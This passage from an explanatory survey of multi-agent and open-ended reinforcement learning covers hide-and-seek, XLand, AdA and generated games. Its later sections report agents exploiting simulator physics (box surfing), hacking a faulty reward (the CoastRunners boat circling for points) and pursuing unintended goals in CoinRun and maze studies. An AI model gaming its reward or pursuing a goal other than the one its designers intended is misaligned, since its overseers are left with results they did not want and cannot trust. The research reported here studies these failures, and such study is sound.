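- Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

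*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such stories from AI research, gives more detail on two of them. Early versions of the arena had no outer boundary. The hiders ran backwards while holding a wall between themselves and the seekers, so the seekers could never see them. The researchers stopped this by adding boundary walls and the penalty for straying. The hiders then found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it would pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

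Dharna and colleagues class these as flaws in the environment, not a badly specified reward. The reward measured hiding and seeking correctly, but the simulated physics allowed ways of doing them that nobody had intended. PPO has no way to separate intended strategies from unintended ones. It reinforces both climbing a ramp and surfing on a box because the seekers saw more of the hiders afterwards.

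### Comparison with agents that seek novelty

Novelty bonuses, which had worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, are another way to get agents to interact with objects without rewarding a particular use. Baker and colleagues put agents in the same kind of arena and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. One version counted how often each arrangement of boxes on the floor had occurred, so an agent could earn a bonus only by moving boxes to new places. Another did the same for the full state that the hide-and-seek agents observed. The researchers also tried random network distillation, the prediction-error bonus from the previous section.

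The novelty-seeking agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose and built no recognisable shelter. The more information the count included, the less they did with the objects. This is to be expected, because an agent whose count includes its own position and speed can find new states just by moving about. Even a count of box positions rewards a useless arrangement as much as a wall. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, reaching a new room usually meant getting further in the game.

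OpenAI concluded that competition would be a more scalable way to produce skills relevant to people as environments grow. The evidence is partly subjective, because the researchers compared the behaviours by eye. The comparison also favoured the hide-and-seek agents, because people already know the game and can recognise a good move in it.

### Five tests of what the agents had learned

The researchers designed five new tasks with the same kinds of objects to get a measurement that did not depend on how the behaviour looked. They compared a network trained on hide-and-seek with one trained on a count-based novelty bonus and one that started from random weights. In four of the tasks, they trained all three networks further to see whether the earlier experience led to faster learning or a better final result.

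Object Counting tests whether the network keeps track of objects it can no longer see. The agent is fixed in place and watches six boxes move left or right until they disappear behind a wall. It then reports how many went each way. For this test, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its memory. The hide-and-seek network did slightly worse than the novelty-trained one.

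In Lock and Return, the agent must find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to where it started, so it has to remember its starting point in the meantime. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than the other two.

Sequential Lock has four boxes spread over three rooms that have ramps but no doors. The agent must use the ramps to get from room to room and lock the boxes in a certain order. It isn't told the order, so it has to try the boxes and remember which ones it has locked. The hide-and-seek network again had a slight advantage.

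In Construction from Blueprint, the agent has to put a box on each of up to four marked sites in an open room with eight boxes. Training on hide-and-seek helped a little here as well.

Shelter Construction is the task closest to what the hiders had been doing. The agent has eight boxes, three of them elongated, and must build a shelter around a stationary cylinder. The network trained on hide-and-seek reached the same final reward as a network that started from random weights, but it learned slightly more slowly.

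Hide-and-seek training therefore helped modestly on three of the five tasks, but not on the one most like building a fort. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were entangled, meaning that its ability to place boxes was tied to the circumstances of the game and hard to adapt separately. They think the three gains came from reusing the network's general way of representing objects and space, and that the other two tasks required reusing the skills themselves.

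A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers repeated the tests with copies of the network saved at different stages of training. On the manipulation tasks, a copy from stage one, when the agents only ran and chased, did as well as copies saved after the agents had learned to build shelters and use ramps.

### Did the agents invent tools?

A headline in Quanta Magazine said that the machines had invented new tools, which became the popular reading of the experiment. That reading has some merit. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls, although they were never rewarded for touching a ramp, and nobody on the team expected box surfing. The agents also could not have relied on a memorised series of moves, as the Go-Explore search did, because the arena changed from episode to episode.

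"Invented" is too strong a word for what the agents did. The designers had put the ramps in the arena, made them climbable, and given the agents one action for grabbing and another for locking. The agents discovered a use for these things after tens of millions of games in which that use would have been rewarded. The transfer tests also suggest that they had not acquired a general understanding of tools, because an agent that understood what a wall of boxes does should have had a head start when asked to put one around a cylinder.

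The tests measure how quickly a network adapts to a new task, so they may miss a skill that the network has but brief retraining fails to bring out. OpenAI argues that the agents could move objects precisely, since they did so in every game, but could not use that ability elsewhere with little training. Either way, there is little evidence that the agents could use ramps and boxes for anything other than hide-and-seek.

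Bowen Baker, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". His colleague Igor Mordatch said that their behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods in the work and doubted that it added much after the successes of self-play in the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

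Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work was meant to train agents for one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability of people and higher animals to solve new problems. Judging by the five tests, the hide-and-seek agents were trained for one niche.

### Replications and faster training

In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the first four stages using the original environment, network design and PPO settings on their own training system. Their agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster than in the original work. Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, was also on this team, so the replication is not fully independent. When the team doubled the size of the arena, the agents took almost twice as long to reach the same stage with the same computing power. The largest runs used more than 15,000 processor cores. The four stages they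 report do not include box surfing.

A smaller attempt shows how much the original result depended on scale. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained flying agents in a building with doors and windows. In 3.3 million steps of ordinary training, the hiders learned only to run away. They learned to barricade themselves in after the researchers added four levels of increasing difficulty and a reward for each door or window the hiders closed. The original claim was that agents would learn to do this without a reward for handling objects or a curriculum designed by people, so this was a different experiment.

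Self-play's curriculum can also be improved, because it makes the opponents harder but always starts the game from the beginning. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chain of n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which one player scores only by winning every round. With random play, that happens once in 3ⁿ games on average. If training begins with the last round and works backwards, the number of games needed grows in proportion to n.

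Their method stores situations from earlier games and restarts play from some of them. It favours situations where the estimated value is changing quickly or the two players' estimates disagree, because the agents still have something to learn there. In hide-and-seek, many games therefore began with the hiders already next to a box while they were learning to build forts. In the simpler one-room version, the agents went through all four stages with half the experience ordinary self-play needed. Like Go-Explore, the method needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen situation.

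Simulation has also become much faster. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment to run at more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, simulating the 31.7 billion frames of the default run would take under five hours, not counting the time needed to train the network.

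### Self-play and hide-and-seek with pretrained models

Researchers now use self-play to train language models too. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems for another to solve, and learns to pitch them at the limit of what the solver can do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that such training tends to collapse unless something controls which examples enter the training data and ties the reward to reality. In hide-and-seek, the simulator tied the reward to reality by calculating who could see whom.

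*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with a pretrained model instead of networks trained from scratch. One hider prepares the arena, and then one seeker takes its turn. The agents see the arena only through images that a video model generates from the simulator's geometry, and they act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews what happened and writes lessons for the next round in a "playbook", which starts empty.

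The hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4, and the seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10. The hiders took at most 20 games and the seekers at most 50, compared with about 25 million and 100 million for the original agents. In one game a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

The abstract of *AgentGarten* presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency, but the main text warns against reading the numbers as a direct ratio. The model already had abstract knowledge of objects and tools from its earlier training and had to learn to apply it through images and short programs, while the 2019 agents had to discover from the score alone that a ramp was useful.

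## XLand: one agent trained on a very large set of games

The hide-and-seek agents became good at one game, but little of that skill carried over to other tasks with the same boxes and ramps. A team at DeepMind tried to produce broader skills by training one agent on about 700,000 games. With so many games, memorising the solution to any one helps little. The agent does better by learning habits that work in most of them, such as searching for the object named in its goal. Those habits should also help in games it has never played.

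*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D environment built to train agents on a very large set of games. A program generates XLand's landscapes and the rules of its games. The first agents learned from scratch, and neither they nor later agents were given human examples.

### How XLand generates a task

A task in XLand consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players.

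To build a world, the program fills a grid with floor tiles at up to six heights and joins some of them with ramps. It then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. It makes some worlds by a process that resembles evolution, altering an existing world and keeping the new version only if an agent looking for an object there succeeds at least once but fewer than 50 times in 100 attempts. The worlds that pass this test therefore get harder as the agent improves.

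Goals combine simple statements about the world. Each statement uses one of four relations (near, on, see or hold), as in "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid", and a goal can also require the opposite. XLand has 212 such statements. A goal can offer up to three options with up to three statements each, which allows more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Hide-and-seek is one of the simplest:

seeker: see(me, opponent)

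hider: not see(opponent, me)

A player earns a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is true. An episode has 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so no score can exceed 900. The agent receives an image from its own viewpoint and a code for its goal, but not the other players' goals. Its policy doesn't receive the reward either, so it has to recognise from the image whether it has succeeded. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or sends an object or player back to its starting point.

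At first the other players either stood still or acted at random. The team then trained five generations of agents, and the best agent of each generation joined the pool of co-players for the next. For their first 4 billion steps, new agents also learned to imitate the choices of the previous generation's best agent.

### Choosing the tasks and keeping score

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before using a task for training, the program therefore had the agent play it ten times and a player that acts at random play it ten times. It accepted the task only if

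- the agent rarely got a high score;
- the agent usually beat the random player by a set margin;
- the random player did badly.

A task in which the agent never scores fails the second test. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents side by side with different thresholds and periodically replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. When they removed the task filter from a later stage of training, the agent's score on its weaker games fell by about 65%.

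The first two generations also had an unusual reward. Once the agent had achieved its goal, it earned the next reward by undoing it, then another by achieving it again. This encouraged the agent to keep moving objects, whereas with the ordinary reward, moving an object could undo a goal the agent had already achieved. Agents trained from scratch without either this reward or the task filter learned nothing useful.

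Raw scores are hard to compare between games, because an agent that has to cross a maze first has less time left to earn points. For each goal, the team took the agent's average score against the co-players it did worst against, and divided it by the best such score that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve. They then ranked the results and recorded every percentile from the worst game to the median. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more, so high scores in a few games could not make up for failure in others.

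The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the generated test tasks. It reached at least 82% of the reference score on 90% of them, and its median was 112%. The reference scores are based on other agents from the same project, so a median above 100% does not mean that the agent played as well as a person or close to perfectly.

The agent scored on a task if it achieved the goal for at least one step out of 900. Most of the tasks on which it never scored required it to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The team judged these impossible for people too, and with them excluded, the agent scored on every generated test task. The paper's claim about "every one of our humanly solvable evaluation levels" is based on this result.

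### Hand-written games and trial and error

It is hard to tell what skill a generated task requires, so Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 out of 900 points and earned some reward on 36 of the 42 tasks.

In capture the flag, the agent usually fetched the opponent's cube and brought it home, whereas its predecessor often got lost on the way back. Another task rewards the agent while a sphere on a slope is off the bottom floor and the agent isn't holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, collecting reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and often wedged it between its own body and a wall, so it could stand still and collect reward for the rest of the episode.

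When the agent had no ready solution, it tended to move things around until something worked. In one task it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed all three together, turned to look at them, and kept rearranging them. After about 50 seconds it happened on a correct arrangement, looked at it and stopped. Since it received no reward signal, it must have recognised the arrangement by sight.

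In another task, the target was on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to move objects around when nothing else works. The agent could not make ramps reliably. In the reported results, it earned no reward on a hand-written task that requires climbing with the help of objects, and it also failed when it needed several ramps.

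In another task that the agent failed, a chasm separated it from its target. The agent walked in and could not get out. None of its training worlds had a place it could not escape, so it had never had a reason to avoid one.

The agent also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was programmed to follow it. The team had removed very similar goals from the generated test set as impossible, but an agent could achieve this one only if it tested how the other player would react. The agent learned to do it after 100 million more training steps on this task, which took about 30 minutes of computing time. Over a range of hand-written tasks, the same amount of extra training raised its reward by 340% on average, while agents that started from random weights mostly earned nothing. The broad training had therefore helped the agent learn even some games it could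 not yet play.

### AdA: learning a hidden rule in a few trials

The XLand agent had one attempt at each new game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor at DeepMind, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which gets several attempts and uses the earlier ones to improve the later ones.

A later version of XLand added production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and other objects may appear in their place. The program can hide all or part of a rule from the agent, which then has to discover it by experiment.

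AdA plays a task in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory. In training, an episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task, and rewards from all of them counted. Training therefore reinforced policies that used what happened in earlier trials to get more reward in later ones. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning, because slow training of the weights produces an agent that can learn quickly. At test time the weights stay fixed, and AdA keeps everything it learns about a new task in its memory. Its policy also receives the reward from the previous step, which the earlier XLand agent's policy did not.

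One hand-written test, Wrong Pair Disappears, requires the agent to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube in the world. Two hidden rules are at work. Call three of the objects A, B and C, and suppose the rules are:

A near B → black cube

A near C → nothing

The agent has to bring A and B together. If it tries A with C first, it loses an ingredient and cannot make the cube until the next trial. The landscape makes the search harder because it limits the agent's view and has drops that the agent cannot climb back up.

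In the first trial or two, AdA tries different combinations and reaches either the solution or the dead end. After the reset, its memory still includes the results of those combinations. Once it has found the solution, it collects the right objects by shorter routes and combines them sooner. This raises its score because the reward accumulates for as long as it holds the cube. In a 40-second trial, an agent that gets the cube after 30 seconds earns a quarter of the maximum, and one that gets it after 10 seconds earns three-quarters. With eight trials, AdA's score in the last one is close to that of a version with extra training on the test tasks.

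Bauer and colleagues call the early behaviour hypothesis-driven exploration. It is more systematic than random movement, but one result suggests that AdA does not plan its experiments ahead. The agent receives the number of remaining trials as an input, so an agent that planned ahead might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to learn more for the other seven. AdA's first-trial scores were practically the same whether it had one trial or eight. The team notes that keeping the early reward could be the best policy for these tasks, or that the training may have discouraged early sacrifices by discounting later rewards.

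### The comparison with human players

The researchers recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. People cannot forget a task and start again, so each person played a given task only once, with a fixed number of trials between one and eight.

Both the human players and AdA improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. The players had complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also plotted each group's results relative to its own best. The adjusted results show how quickly each group approached its best, regardless of any difference in final skill.

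People and AdA did not always succeed at the same tasks. People could solve Spacer Tool, in which two objects must come together but vanish if the player lifts or touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. AdA could not solve it, and Bauer and colleagues point out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better than people on a crowded plateau where one clumsy movement knocks the ingredients over the edge.

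The "human timescale" in the paper's title applies only to the minutes spent on each new task. AdA had already trained in XLand for 100 billion steps, which would take more than a century even at 30 steps per second. The people had practiced on 23 tasks and had a lifetime of experience handling real objects.

### Model size, memory and number of tasks

For memory, AdA has a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can use stored information from earlier steps. Bauer and colleagues varied the Transformer's size, how far back the memory reached and the number of tasks available for training.

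| What they varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Transformer | 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger networks scored higher, especially with more trials |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory helped, especially on the tasks where the agent was weakest |
| Training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the gain was greater for the larger network |

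Larger networks did better only under some conditions. A 265-million-parameter network outperformed one with 23 million parameters only when it spent its first 4 billion training steps imitating an already trained agent. Without this teacher, it did worse. These comparisons gave every network the same number of training steps, but larger networks need more computation per step. When total computation was held equal, scores peaked at about 57 million parameters. The team suspected that inefficient software had inflated the amount of computation the large networks needed.

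Scores kept rising as the agent's memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. These memory lengths are theoretical limits. The longest memory stored 700 steps directly, and older events could influence the agent only through traces they had left in what was stored.

The variety of the tasks mattered as well as their number. When all the training took place in a single empty room, performance fell as networks grew beyond 42 million parameters. With thousands of landscapes, performance kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in that experiment. But the two sets of agents had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

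### What "unseen" means

Both teams separated training from testing, so the agents could not have memorised the solutions to the test games. Stooke and colleagues rejected any training game that matched a test game, even if the two matched only after swapping colours, and kept the test landscapes out of training. Bauer and colleagues excluded every test game's combination of goal and rules from training.

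But this kind of novelty is easy to produce. XLand with production rules allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and AdA's training pool held 25 billion of them, so almost any task drawn at random would be new. Test games use the same shapes, colours, relations and physics as training games, and AdA's 1,000 generated test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks. Those training tasks routinely included dead-end rules that used up ingredients, so AdA had met traps like the one in Wrong Pair Disappears many times, though never with that combination of goal and rules.

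Hide-and-seek is a similar case. Stooke and colleagues never trained their agent on the full game, but it had played games in which its goal was to see the other player while that player pursued something else. To play hide-and-seek well, it still had to cope with an opponent trying to stay out of sight.

The hand-written tasks are a stronger test because some of them differ from what the generator produces. The agents were less reliable on these tasks, as with the chasm and the Spacer Tool. Even small regularities in training could affect how an agent behaved in tests. Two of AdA's tests differ only in which cube is the goal. Both have a black cube on the left and a yellow one on the right. With few trials, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube. The team suspects that it had learned to prefer black cubes or going left.

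The agents are also limited because they receive each goal as a code for known objects and relations. Nobody could give either agent a goal with a new relation, such as "inside". The agents also don't have to work out what their goal is, as they would in ARC-AGI-3. XLand and AdA are good evidence that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and AdA can also discover which familiar kind of rule is in force. Both are weak evidence about how an agent would do in games with new kinds of parts.

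### Generated games since 2024

*Kinetix* (2024) applies the same approach to two-dimensional physics. The agent learned from scratch on tens of millions of generated tasks. It could solve some of the held-out test levels, which people had designed, on its first attempt. Those levels used the same kinds of parts as the generated tasks, so they tested new combinations of those parts, as XLand's held-out tests did.

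Later projects have used pretrained models, in some cases to design the levels. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.2 writes both the levels and the policies that play them, as Python code. The levels include grid mazes with locked doors and keys. GPT-5.2 writes several policies for the current level, and the system keeps the best one. GPT-5.2 then writes several harder versions of the level, and the system keeps the one on which the existing policies do worst.

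To avoid losing old skills, COvolve keeps every policy and picks one at random at the start of each episode. It sets the probabilities to maximize the success rate on the worst level. Suppose an older policy succeeds 100% of the time on an old level and 20% on a new one, and a newer policy does the reverse. Using only the newer policy would give a 20% success rate on the old level. Choosing between them with equal probability gives 60% on both.

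In COvolve, GPT-5.2 writes the policies, and no network learns from reward. GPT-5.2's prior knowledge includes the fact that keys open doors, and its policies include A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. Each new level is unseen for the existing policies, but GPT-5.2 then writes the next policy specifically for that level, so that policy's success on it is not a held-out result.

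Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses the company's pretrained model Gemini to play 3D games. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how SIMA 2 improves itself in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, with rewards based on Gemini's judgement. XLand could check exactly whether a goal had been met, whereas a model that judges success from what it sees can be wrong. SIMA 2's tests included games held out of training, but the agent had also learned from examples of reasoning and play, and Gemini already had extensive knowledge of the world.

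Player-1 itself returns to exact rewards. Ouyang and colleagues started with Qwen3.5, a pretrained model that handles text and images, and trained it on 16.4 hours of recorded play from 172 games. They then used PPO to train it in 16 small synthetic games that practise aiming, combat, driving, navigation and the use of menus. This last stage took 51,200 episodes. The team tested the smaller of its two models on 300 Minecraft tasks, with these success rates:

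| Model | Combat tasks | Harvesting tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.8% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| After training on recorded play | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| After the 16 synthetic games | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |
| GameScaling-27B, the best competing model | 28.0% | 13.9% | 23.3% |

Minecraft was held out only from the last stage, and Qwen3.5 had probably learned a good deal about it from text and images. The model had that knowledge before it played the synthetic games, so it cannot explain the jump from 10.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the gain was in combat, and seven of the 16 synthetic games gave practice in combat or aiming. Player-1 improved by less than four percentage points on harvesting, which has no close counterpart in the synthetic games, and remained behind GameScaling there.

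## Mazes, coins and keys: agents that learned the wrong goal

The XLand agents received a code for their goal in every game. Most agents receive only a reward, and what they learn to seek depends on their training. If the cheese is in the same corner of every training maze, an agent that always reaches it may have learned to seek cheese or to go to that corner, and researchers can't tell which until they move the cheese.

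Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a different problem, because its skill didn't carry over either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents from scratch on arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then played levels that differed in one respect.

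### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the hazards and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

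Counting the coins collected can miss this failure, because the coin is sometimes in the agent's way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It made no attempt to get the coin and carried on past it.

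To test whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, which predicts returns during training, gave its highest predictions just in front of the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those predictions. The policy and the critic trained together on the same rewards but learned different substitutes for the coin.

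### Cheese in the corner and too many keys

In the maze experiment, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at that corner, using regions from 1 to 16 squares across. Agents trained with wider regions found the cheese more often in the test, but only those trained with quite large regions stopped using location as a guide.

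In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and this delayed its reward. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

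In training, a key becomes valuable because it leads to a later reward, as the lever in the corridor does. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn than opening chests because it happens more often. As long as keys were scarce, an agent that had the goal of collecting more of them did well.

### Why the reward cannot separate goals that coincide

The reward affects training only through the returns of the episodes the agent plays. If the cheese is always in the corner, a policy that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner can take the same actions and earn the same return in every level. Comparing returns then gives the training algorithm no basis for favoring either policy, and more training on the same kind of level doesn't change that.

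In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to goals that nearly always coincide. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. If returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal has an average return at most α below the best possible. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, the gap is at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the best policy, so it may well stop at one that falls short by that much.

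When the reward fits more than one goal, the network's design and chance can affect which one the agent learns. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to follow colour more than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and found a more complicated explanation. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line in either of those grids. The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line,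 but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem.

An agent that looks for the goal in the green grid can recognise a green line but not a red one. Its apparent preference for a shape or a colour may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of grid. In a version with plain black backgrounds, the choice of grid accounted for a little over half of the variation between agents, so something else was also involved.

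### How much variety corrects the error

The 100,000 CoinRun levels had different layouts, but that variety didn't help because the coin was at the end of every one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried shares down to 1 in 100,000 in three grid games of their own.

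| Game | Levels that distinguish the goals | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin placed at random | 2% greatly reduced the error |
| Cheese in the corner | cheese away from the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish in different places | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | more keys than chests | about 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs evidently depends on the game. Choosing the training levels well also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour levels with high regret, meaning the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it practises on those levels more often. In the corner game, all these methods worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing.

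The best of them worked in all three games at every share above zero, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. When it had to estimate that return from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. If no training level separated the goals, the method worked only when it could edit levels so that they did.

Sometimes training lacks variety because the games are too short. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world where an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields protect the agent and destroy the monsters that run into it. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so it learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone, so it got fewer apples. An agent trained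 on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the world without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

### When the reward itself is wrong

In all these games the reward correctly expressed what the designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where it did not, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

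DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as intermediate rewards that changed which policy was best. Rewarding every pull of the lever in the corridor would have had the same effect.

The agent's score on its own reward distinguishes the two problems. The boat scored very well by doing the wrong thing, while the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin had moved. More varied racecourses wouldn't help the boat if circling still earned more reward than finishing, but a small share of levels with moved coins helped the CoinRun agent. Box surfing in hide-and-seek differed from both because the fault was in the simulated physics.

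Another of Shah and colleagues' agents pursued the wrong goal even though its input included its past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order it didn't know. In training, the agent was accompanied by a bot that knew the order, and learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and kept losing points.

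### Inside the maze network

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred an agent's goal from its behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They chose one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a 3.5-million-parameter network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region.

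They first collected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to seek the corner. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. Using three distances (cheese to corner, and fork to cheese both in steps and in a straight line), the team could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The distances therefore explain some of the agent's choices but leave many unexplained.

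About halfway through the network there are 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers whose positions correspond roughly to positions in the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 in which high values marked the place of the cheese. They then tested whether the network used this information:

- **Swapping channels.** The team replaced the numbers in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.
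- **Changing one number.** There are 32,768 numbers at this point in the network. The team set a single one, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner.
- **Subtracting the cheese.** The team recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and subtracted the difference while the agent played. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often behaving as though there were none.

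These tests show that the network contains a movable marker for one of its targets, and that this marker influences where the agent goes. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Adding the cheese difference instead of subtracting it had no effect on how often the agent sought cheese. The reverse was true of a similar adjustment for the corner, which drew the agent there when added but didn't keep it away when subtracted. The researchers could not explain why each adjustment worked in only one direction, and they did not find the circuits for seeking the corner.

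### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what an agent will seek in new situations from the goals it trained on. Their agents moved through small random mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other step took away 0.1. Twelve agents trained on a single object for 3 million steps. Another 96 then trained on a second object for the same length of time, for a total of 108 training sequences.

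The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each pair. They used 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and some had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training had never required the agents to choose between two goals, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, using three-quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties. Three patterns stood out:

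- Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. This is the reverse of the yellow-gem result, so neither preference is a general rule for such agents.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a strong preference for blue things and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals could block a new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more, but it cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

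#### How latent policy gradients work

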